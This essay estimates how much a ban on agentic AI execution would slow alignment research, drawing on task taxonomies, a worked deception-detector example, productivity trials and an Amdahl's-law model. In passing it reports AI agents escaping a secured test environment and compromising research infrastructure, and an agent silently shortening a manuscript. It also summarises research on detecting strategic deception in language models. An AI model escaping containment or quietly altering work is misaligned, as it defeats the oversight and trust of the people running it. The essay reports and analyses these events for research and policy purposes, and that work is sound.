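# Execution and judgment in alignment research: what a ban on AI agents would cost

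## Execution and judgment in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of it looks like ordinary engineering, such as training a small model, running tests, or repairing a broken script. Some of it looks more like philosophy, such as working out what it would mean for a language model to lie. AI systems now help with both, and the most capable ones can carry out long stretches of the engineering on their own. A ban on agentic execution would let researchers ask AI systems questions but would not let those systems act, so it would set back some projects much more than others.

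Researchers usually group alignment work into agendas, each with its own question and methods, and five of them give a fair picture of the range. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, mainly its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model worked backward to a false answer inside its own written reasoning. Evaluations researchers build tests of what models can do and what they tend to do. The MASK benchmark, for instance, pressures a model to lie and compares its answer with what it states without that pressure.

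Alignment training changes the model itself. Researchers write out values and rules in plain language and train the model to follow them. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a 2025 review of the field, lists this approach as model specs and constitutions. In August 2026 Anthropic had AI agents do some of the work on alignment training, searching for methods that reduce deception, sycophancy (flattering the user) and other common failures. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can use AI to help them judge work they could not judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Alignment theorists work on concepts and proofs, such as a formal account of what an agent is, or of when a system can be defended against a hidden backdoor. Much of this theoretical work needs no running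 model, at least at first.

### Agents and answer-only assistants

Execution is carrying out a task whose goal and method are already settled. Judgment is deciding what to study, how to define it, and what a result shows. Both words describe tasks, not people, and most researchers do some of each every day.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a code runner and responding to the results. If a researcher asks for a classifier, the agent writes a script, runs it, reads the error message, fixes the script and reruns it until it produces a result. An answer-only assistant can use the same language model, but it can only reply with text or code, so the researcher has to run the script and paste the error message back.

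The usual reason for wanting the assistant without the agent is safety, because a system that can run code can run unwanted code. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training after its agents got out of a secured test environment, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The company had already strengthened its test security after an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but the upgrades proved insufficient.

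Some researchers would rather build systems that lack agency from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which generates theories about the world and uses them to estimate the probabilities of possible answers. It can only compute these probabilities and has no persistent goals. Its designers expect it to help human scientists and say it could speed up research in fields including AI safety. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing the idea, describes agency as a combination of affordances (a system's means of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which varies by degree. It wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor.

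An answer-only assistant is a cruder design. Removing an ordinary language model's tools limits what it can do but doesn't change its goals, if it has any. A ban on agentic execution would therefore protect more against a system that acts badly than against one that gives bad advice.

That limit matters for another argument against research agents, which doesn't involve escape or sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks" that people find hard to supervise, so agents with no hidden aims could still produce safety assessments that are convincing and catastrophically wrong. This is a stronger argument against handing over judgment than against letting a machine run code, and a researcher who accepts an assistant's reasoning too readily could make the same kind of error.

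### Four ways of dividing the work

When Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, they already described engineering tasks as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Four more recent schemes divide research work more finely, each by a different criterion.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US database of occupations and their tasks, sorts more than sixty AI R&D tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run", for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping public services up. The staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely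 to automate its parts at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, which is skill at telling, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe. However, the list describes work at frontier AI companies in general, and research such as proving theorems about agency fits poorly in it.

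David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, starts from what makes a task easy for AI to take over, and names five properties:

- how cheaply one can verify the output
- how well specified the task is
- how fast and tight the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that type of work
- how many fields the task draws together

Alignment research tasks tend to fall into four natural groups. Category A is specified technical execution, such as running a benchmark suite on a new model or implementing a protocol from a written specification. Category B is open-ended technical work within one domain, such as working out what a feature inside a model represents or designing a test for sycophancy. Category C is formalization, or turning a vague concern into a precise question that someone can test or prove. Africa, who considers this the main bottleneck,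 gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that one could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Category D is conceptual and strategic judgment, such as deciding what the field should focus on.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) sorts alignment work by its purpose. In empirical research, which Cotton-Barratt counts as science, people design and run experiments for a given notion of what they are aiming at. In conceptual research, they improve that notion, including the ways of measuring it. Direct work, which he counts as engineering, makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by carefully auditing its training data.

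Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people tell good work from bad. "Number-go-up" research is at one end of the scale, where the main question is whether a clear metric improved, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Normal science is in the middle. Researchers may argue about what an experiment shows, but they can run another one or check the mathematics. Conceptual research is at the far end, where people can only test the work by thinking and arguing about it at the time. The skill a piece of work required doesn't affect where it falls on the scale. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could check it through predictions and formal methods. Work can also move along the scale. Ideas about deceptive alignment began as theory, and some of them became testable as models grew more capable.

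The table places six tasks in each scheme. Most of the tasks are Africa's own examples. The other placements follow from each author's definitions, and a few are debatable.

| Task | Epoch AI | Africa | Cotton-Barratt | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an existing benchmark on a new model | Run | A | Empirical | Number-go-up or normal science |
| Lower one model's rate of sycophancy by further training | Build, run | A or B | Direct | Number-go-up |
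| Prove a lemma by a clear strategy | No obvious place | A | Conceptual | Normal science |
| Design a new test for sycophancy | Design | B | Conceptual | Normal science, if experiments can show whether the test works |
| Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test | Decide, design | C | Conceptual | Conceptual |
| Decide what the field should focus on | Decide | D | Conceptual | Conceptual |

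The schemes agree at the extremes, where running a known benchmark is routine and choosing what the field should pursue is not.

For a ban on agents, the disagreement matters most in test design. Cotton-Barratt grants that designing metrics and benchmarks is currently tightly bound up with empirical research, and is often its hardest part, but still counts it as conceptual because it is easy to imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research without it. Africa treats test design as technical work if it is already clear what to test, but as formalization if somebody still has to decide what would count as deception. These views are close, but the remaining difference affects how much a ban would slow research. If test design is mostly judgment, a ban would leave the hardest part of an evaluations project about as slow as it was. If it is technical work with quick feedback, agents would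 have been speeding it up, so a ban would slow the project more.

Some execution doesn't require an agent. Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear is execution, even though Cotton-Barratt's definition classes this kind of theoretical work as conceptual. An answer-only assistant can write out such a proof because the work requires only text.

### A worked example: a detector for deception

Suppose a team wants to build a detector that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm when the model is deceptive. Two papers together cover the whole course of such a project. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built and compared such detectors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked what it would take to know whether such a detector works. The labels "execution" and "judgment" below follow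 the definitions above and do not come from either team.

The project begins with choosing a concern to study, which requires judgment. Models mislead people in many ways, and Smith and colleagues argue for concentrating on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They reason that developers can measure flattery from behaviour and probably train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically and understands its own situation might also work against the measurements.

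Next, somebody has to define deception well enough to label examples of it, which also takes judgment and is the hardest part of the project. Smith and colleagues adapt a framework from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining works. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will lead an opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues want a detector to catch only this last kind of deception.

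Language models are hard to place on that ladder. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, it will mislead Alice, but this is more likely a trained response than an attempt to change her beliefs. Roleplay also makes models hard to classify. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it plays a secret service agent with a breach to hide, the model lied to the president and added stage directions about its own posture, which looks more like writing fiction than deceiving anyone. A prompt may even change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been honest. They call the design of deception evaluations the primary bottleneck for progress in this research.

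Even the definition required some execution. To measure how seriously models take such prompts, Smith and colleagues had to give them to several models and count how often each judged them plausible.

Building the data takes both execution and judgment. In Natarajan and colleagues' data, the model's response is a plain statement of fact, beginning for example "The blue whale is the...", and follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. Writing more instructions was routine enough to hand to an AI system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 further pairs, 23 based on a published taxonomy of deception and 34 that varied the wording. Choosing the taxonomy and deciding to add control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking took judgment.

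Training the detector is execution. The detector is a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. It takes the activations $h$ at one layer of the model, averaged over the response, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ comes out high after deceptive instructions and low after honest ones. Standard software does this in seconds once the activations are in hand. One of the settings, however, took some thought. The team left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each response, so that the probe would see the start of the sentence about the whale but not whether "largest" or "smallest" came next. The probe then has to pick up the intent behind the statement, since it cannot see whether the statement is true.

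Varying the settings is execution on a larger scale, and it suits an agent well. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, set of facts, choice of tokens and layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

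The 70.6% is a share of the variance in detector performance, not of anyone's working time, so it doesn't measure how much judgment matters, even though the instruction pair is where a definition of deception enters the experiment. The figure also depends on how widely the team varied each setting, and an AI system wrote most of the candidate instructions. Still, this inexpensive piece of execution narrowed the judgment the researchers had to make, and from then on they fixed the other settings and studied instructions.

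Interpreting the results also takes judgment. The team scored its probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over ten test sets, the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best taxonomy-based probe separately for each test set raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several different things, and they advise organizations to first define the threat they worry about and then build a probe to match.

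The evidence for that reading is decent but uneven. The team picked the probes behind the 0.797 after seeing the scores, which inflates that score. A fairer test used synthetic data where the type of deception was known beforehand. The probe matched to each type beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the top three probes for only 8. The team accepts that the probes may partly detect a general signal of deceptive intent.

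Five of the ten test sets come from MASK, and most of the models that Smith and colleagues tested rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than real ones. A probe that scores well on these sets may therefore be detecting a model playing a liar. Gemma 3 was the exception, so the objection may have less force against probes trained on its predecessor. Training more probes would not settle what they detect until someone decides what would count as evidence either way.

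Once the claims are fixed, writing up the research is mostly execution, such as describing the method and drawing the figures. Deciding how broadly the claims apply takes judgment. For example, Natarajan and colleagues chose to warn that they had studied only English conversation and question answering, and that their probes might not work on agents that plan and use tools.

Small decisions of this sort also come up well outside deception research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science relies on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Someone then has to work out whether the sources were measuring the same thing, so even an ordinary empirical lookup can require settling a question of definition.

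Execution and judgment are better understood as two ends of a range. When we call a step execution, we claim that its remaining choices are small and that a competent colleague could make them without consulting whoever set the task. Small choices can still do damage, since a mistake about which tokens to drop may go unnoticed in a finished result.

### Four components

Sixty tasks are too many to quantify individually, and the steps of the detector project describe only one kind of research. Four components are a workable compromise for estimating the losses from a ban.

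| Component | What it includes | Steps of the detector project | Nearest categories in the four schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Building data, training and testing models, varying the settings | Build data, train the detector, vary settings | Epoch AI's "run", with parts of "design" and "analyze"; Africa's A and B; Cotton-Barratt's empirical and much direct work |
| Infrastructure | The shared code and computing systems that experiments depend on | Very little | Epoch AI's "build" and the cluster work under "run"; Africa's A |
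| Theory and direction | Choosing problems, defining terms, proving results, setting priorities | Choose the concern, define deception | Epoch AI's "decide"; Africa's C and D; Cotton-Barratt's and Carlsmith's conceptual research |
| Writing and checking | Working out what results support, finding errors, drafting | Interpret, write up | Epoch AI's "communicate" and the rest of "analyze" |

Experiments and infrastructure are mostly execution, theory and direction are mostly judgment, and writing and checking involve a good deal of both. Defining what a test should measure belongs to theory and direction, while building the test belongs to experiments. This split follows Africa's division more closely than Cotton-Barratt's. Proofs count as theory even when they are pure execution, because the same people usually do both and neither requires a machine that acts.

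Research agendas combine execution and judgment in very different proportions. Work is execution-bound if its pace depends mainly on execution, and judgment-bound if it depends mainly on judgment. For example, a team that knows exactly what it wants to measure and has forty models to measure it on is execution-bound. According to Smith and colleagues, deception detection is judgment-bound for now because researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

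## What a ban on agentic execution removes and leaves

How much an execution-bound team would lose depends partly on how strict the ban is. The strictest ban would let the assistant only answer questions. A looser rule would let it read the project's files, propose commands and see their output, but a person would have to approve and run each command. The loosest rule would let agents act on their own inside a confined environment, such as a group of machines with no internet access and no connection to the company's other systems. Unless stated otherwise, "ban" means the answer-only rule.

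### One bug under three rules

Suppose the team building the deception detector has a script that should collect activations and train a probe, but it doesn't work. One run fails because two arrays have different shapes, and several others fail because the graphics processor runs out of memory. Then a run finishes, but the probe does no better than guessing because the script paired the labels with the wrong responses. Say the team needs eight runs of ten minutes each before everything works.

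Under the answer-only rule, a researcher starts each run, waits for it to fail, and pastes the error message and the relevant code into the conversation. The assistant replies with a corrected script, and the researcher copies it back. If this exchange takes five minutes each time, the eight runs take 40 minutes of the researcher's work on top of 80 minutes of computing.

If the researcher only has to approve commands, there is nothing to copy, and handling time might drop to half a minute per run. But the assistant still stops whenever the researcher is away, and approval protects only against commands that someone reads.

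A confined agent makes all eight attempts by itself. A researcher who starts it at six in the evening may find a working detector in the morning, while under either of the stricter rules a crash at ten past six can halt work until morning. But if the script needs a model or a code library from outside the environment, the confined agent has to wait until somebody brings it in.

| Step | Assistant only answers | Person approves each command | Agent in a confined environment |
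|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | AI | AI | AI |
| Run it | Person | Person, on the AI's proposal | AI |
| Read the output | Person, who pastes it back | AI and person | AI |
| Start another attempt | Person | Person, on the AI's proposal | AI |
| Handling time over eight runs (assumed) | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | Close to none |
| Work continues overnight | Only by fixed scripts | Only by fixed scripts | Yes |

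The ban would add work to every pass through this loop, so it matters most for tasks that take many short attempts. It would add very little to writing a long program that runs correctly on the second try, but a lot to making a ten-line change to a training set-up that takes thirty tries. Researchers would also lose parallel attempts. Several agents can each pursue a different explanation for the useless probe, but one person relaying messages by hand can't keep many such conversations going at once.

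### What survives, and how people could make up the rest

An answer-only assistant can still write a whole program in one reply, reason at length about a strange result, prove a lemma or criticize a plan. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), which tests AI decision-makers in a game and a conveyor simulator, gives an idea of how much of an agent's work these tasks cover. It discloses that its research agents proposed and criticized experiment designs, wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, launched and monitored the runs, and drafted analyses.

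Under a ban, people would have to take over the launching and monitoring. The assistant could still write the scripts, but it couldn't test them. The other jobs need only text, as long as somebody pastes in the results. The team's safeguards could stay in place because they were ordinary scripts and human review. The team ran every analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on real results. These safeguards also caught a draft in which an agent had silently shortened the manuscript, an error that an answer-only assistant could make just as easily.

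Conventional software can do some of the execution that a ban would remove. A job queue can restart crashed runs, reduce the amount of data per step when memory runs out, and keep experiments running overnight. Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes came from varying four settings, which a few nested loops can do without an agent. Programs that pick the next setting based on earlier scores existed long before language models. A researcher could ask the assistant for ten possible fixes in one reply, and a script that runs the same tests on all ten overnight.

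These methods work when somebody has foreseen the kind of failure. A script can lower memory use because its author expected memory to run out, but it won't detect that labels are attached to the wrong responses unless it already contains a check for that. It would also take only a dozen lines of code to turn the assistant into an agent, by sending each error message to a language model and running whatever comes back. A workable ban would therefore have to let scripts choose among options a person has already set, but forbid them to run code that a model writes during the run.

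### The case for research AI that doesn't act

Some researchers think AI could contribute most of its scientific value without acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that neither generating hypotheses nor designing good experiments requires human-like agency. The Scientist AI it proposes would only estimate probabilities. People could also use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

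Probabilities are enough to choose an experiment. In the standard statistical approach, a researcher picks the experiment $e$ with the largest expected information gain,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(T \mid y, e)\right],$$

where $H(T)$ is the present uncertainty about which theory $T$ is right, and the other term is the average uncertainty that would remain after seeing the result $y$.

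Suppose a probe detects either an intent to deceive or roleplay, and the two theories are equally likely. If both predict an alarm 90% of the time on a lying character in a story, testing the probe on such a story won't help distinguish them. On an honest character, the intent theory might predict an alarm 20% of the time and the roleplay theory 90%, so a single test would provide about 0.4 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. A system can calculate this without having goals or running anything.

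A good enough predictor might reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but somebody would still have to run them, and the predictor would mainly contribute to judgment. LawZero's design also allows some action, so in practice it looks closer to confinement than to an answer-only rule. When the wider system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit does this, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky. The safety case concerns hidden goals in the predictor and doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of it, which LawZero is now researching.

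Before coding agents worked well, some alignment researchers expected narrow skills to be enough. They thought an AI that wrote excellent code but was unremarkable at everything else could still make interpretability experiments much faster. Sceptics replied that an AI able to speed up alignment research significantly would have to learn from its results over a long project, as a good researcher does, and that this ability would bring back the dangers a narrow tool was meant to avoid.

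The sceptics' reply conflates speeding up research with taking it over. Speeding it up is easier, since an AI with no interesting ideas could still save a great deal of time if it reliably finished week-long machine-learning tasks. Some researchers have guessed that this could make safety work five to ten times faster. Such tasks would have to take up at least 80% of the work time for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one, which is much more plausible for some research agendas than for others.

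But an AI that carries out a week of experiments by itself is an agent, even if its ideas are dull. So the hope for narrow skills is a reason to think research agents needn't be brilliant, but little reason to think researchers could do without them. Bengio's argument better supports an answer-only rule, though it depends on a kind of predictor that doesn't yet exist at the scale of today's language models.

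### Trials of agents against weaker tools

The trial closest to a test of the ban is small and already old. For *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot offered autocomplete and chat but left people to run the code. In random order, each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can run commands. The tasks were to fix bugs in real software, add features to it, or collect and analyse data from the web.

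The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. On the tasks they solved correctly, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. When Chen and colleagues included the time the agent worked alone, the average with the agent rose to 27.9 minutes.

The agent made the students about twice as fast by one measure and no faster by the other. The first measure is more relevant to a researcher who has other work to do in the meantime or runs several agents at once, and the second to a team that needs one result before it can decide anything else. The students were also much more likely to get a correct result with the agent.

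Much of the difference came from debugging steps that people would have to take over under a ban. With Copilot, the students ran all the code themselves and spent a lot of time setting up the software environment, about eight minutes in one student's case. With the agent, they rarely had to mention the environment. None of the students solved the data-analysis tasks without the agent.

This pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The times cover only correct solutions, and Copilot users produced few of those. The students had also never used a coding agent before. Three of the paper's four authors also listed an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Agents and chat assistants have both improved greatly since then, so the gap could now be wider or narrower.

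A gap also appears on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), non-agentic systems levelled off near 20%, while the best agent reached 78.4%. The review attributes most of the gain to the software around the model. Its own figures make that doubtful, because developers also put better models inside the agents as scores rose from 33.2% to 78.4%. The 20% also understates what a researcher and an assistant could do together, because the benchmark has no human to paste back error messages.

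Agents can also leave people with a weaker grasp of their own work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to extend their websites using only the chatbot, and the agent users did little better than the others.

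That chatbot was far weaker than a real answer-only assistant, which could have written the whole website in one reply. The study therefore probably overstates both the time a ban would add and the understanding it would preserve, since people can paste in a program without reading it. The study also offers weak evidence about the effect of approving each command. Among the agent users, those who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.777 on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through by sending another request averaged 0.615. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the first group tended to know more to begin with.

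An agent can be faster than people but less accurate. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent was quicker at tasks in graphical software than people using a chat assistant, but it got 79.2% of the tasks right, compared with 91.7% for the people.

Larger studies mostly compare working with some AI to working with none. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which Cui and colleagues found that those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The assistants were early tools that mainly suggested code, so a ban on agents would leave most of those gains in place.

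The best evidence on successive generations of tools comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive and autonomous agents brought the increase to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all the tools.

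These figures imply that if developers went back from agents to autocomplete, the same number of commits would take about twice as long ($2.8/1.4 = 2.0$), but the same number of releases would take only about 18% longer ($1.3/1.1 \approx 1.18$). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. Developers weren't randomly assigned to tools, and autocomplete is a poor stand-in for a modern assistant. Still, the study suggests that a gain in code written can be much larger than the gain in completed work.

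### METR's two trials

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent they used had limited abilities and worked interactively instead of on its own. The tools tested are now nearly two years old, so the result is not good evidence about current agents.

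METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for a task was a less reliable measure than before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models materially speed developers up, but that METR's trial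 method can no longer measure by how much.

Self-reported gains are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier cases where people had misjudged their speed.

No trial covers alignment researchers, and none of these trials compares agents with a full-strength answer-only assistant in any kind of research. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. This trial won't provide the missing comparison, because its groups differ in the strength of their models and not in whether the AI can act. Its results aren't public yet.

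The existing studies are also hard to pool. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

The closest natural experiment comes from OpenAI. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions.

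Early evidence emerged on August 7 that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI required researchers to run it in higher-security environments. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's allocation of graphics processors (GPUs) to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after August 7. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power. For every 100 units allocated before the drop, Astra's share fell from about 25 to 10, other models' share rose from about 75 to 87, and the total fell by about two.

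OpenAI describes this as consistent with substitution, meaning researchers found other uses for processors they could no longer use for Astra. The figures don't measure how much research the company lost. A processor counts as fully used whether it is running a crucial experiment or one somebody started because the machine was free. A project that needed Astra could have stalled for weeks without affecting the total.

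The drop could also overstate the loss. Between July 20 and August 6, tests of the new safety and security measures accounted for most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments, so some of the work that disappeared may have been finished. The comparison covers one week, and OpenAI had no similar group of researchers working without the restrictions.

The restrictions also differed from a ban because they limited the models in training and where those models could run, which makes them a case of confinement. OpenAI's researchers were still using coding agents every day in mid-August. A ban would take away those agents but not the processors, so the scarce resource would be people's time. Just as OpenAI moved its processors, researchers might then move their hours away from experiments and towards work that an answer-only assistant can still speed up. They would look just as busy, so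 a count of hours worked would not show the loss.

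## Calculating the slowdown

A better measure is how long the same project would take with and without agents. Nobody has timed alignment projects this way, but we can estimate the difference from how much of a project's time goes to each kind of work and how much each tool speeds up that work.

### Amdahl's law

The method comes from computer design. By the 1960s, some engineers expected the next large gains in computing to come from linking many processors. Amdahl (1967), of IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, which apparently had to be done in sequence. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. This overhead alone would limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors worked on the rest.

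Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument out as a formula. If a fraction $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and $N$ processors share the rest, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

When $s$ is 0.2, ten processors make the whole job 3.6 times faster, and a thousand make it just under 5 times faster. The speedup stays below 5 however many processors are used.

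The same reasoning works for research if we replace processors with AI tools. A speedup is then the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Let $w_i$ be the share of a project's time that work of type $i$ would take with no AI, so that the shares add up to 1. Let $a_i$ be the speedup for that work with agents, and $q_i$ the speedup with an answer-only assistant. As a fraction of the time without AI, the project takes

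$$T_{\text{agents}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{a_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{ban}} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{q_i}.$$

The slowdown factor is the ratio of the two:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{ban}}}{T_{\text{agents}}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i/q_i}{\sum_i w_i/a_i}.$$

A factor of 1.6 means the project takes 60% longer under the ban.

### An illustrative project

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI, execution takes 60% of a project's time and judgment takes the other 40%. Agents make execution 5 times faster, while an answer-only assistant makes it 1.5 times faster. Either tool makes judgment 1.2 times faster, because the researcher can discuss ideas with it.

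| Work | Time without AI | Time with agents | Time under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.400 |
| Judgment | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Whole project | 1.000 | 0.453 | 0.733 |

A project that once took 100 days takes about 45 with agents and 73 under the ban, so the slowdown factor is $0.733/0.453 = 1.62$. Execution alone takes 3.33 times as long under the ban, but the whole project slows by less because judgment takes the same time either way.

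Even if better agents finished all execution instantly, the project would still need 0.333 of its original time for judgment, so the factor would rise only to $0.733/0.333 = 2.2$.

That ceiling holds only if agents speed up judgment no more than an assistant does, and they may do more. A researcher who can test a definition of deception on a real model the same afternoon will probably abandon a bad one sooner. If agents sped up judgment by a factor of 1.5 and the assistant still sped it up by only 1.2, the slowdown factor in the example would be 1.90 and the ceiling would be 2.75.

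The size of $a$ is uncertain even for ordinary coding. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using the agent Claude Code. It uses a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. Using those two values in the example, with everything else unchanged, gives slowdown factors of 1.00 and 1.93. The savings are for tasks that people chose to give to an agent, so the average over all execution is probably lower.

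The factor also depends on the assistant's speedup. If an assistant made execution 2.5 times faster instead of 1.5, the factor would fall from 1.62 to 1.26. The assistant's speedup is the harder number to find, because most studies compare AI tools with no AI at all.

Even with instant execution, the project in the example could go only 3 times faster than it would without AI. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate Anthropic's staff gave of their own gain was 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict reading of such a claim, in which the company would be equally happy if it had no AI but its staff somehow did four hours of work for every hour they do now. To gain that much, a team would need an execution share above 60%, more help with judgment, or some freedom to change what work it does. The staff may also have overestimated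 their gain.

### Why current hours mislead

Suppose the team in the example has used agents for a year. Execution, the only work that involves agents, now takes $0.120/0.453$, or 26%, of its hours. Banning agents would still make the project 62% longer, so execution's current share of hours is a poor guide to the slowdown.

Execution takes few hours because the agents are fast. In the 100-day project, execution has fallen from 60 days to 12. A ban would raise it to 40, adding 28 days to a project that now takes 45.

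Current hours can still give the right answer with a different formula. If $v_i$ is the share of today's time, with agents in use, that goes to work of type $i$, then

$$S = \sum_i v_i\,\frac{a_i}{q_i}.$$

For the example this is $0.265 \times 3.33 + 0.735 \times 1 = 1.62$, as before. Putting today's shares into the original formula would be an error, because that formula requires the shares without AI. The result would be a factor just under 1.2, and the team would underestimate the lost time by more than two thirds.

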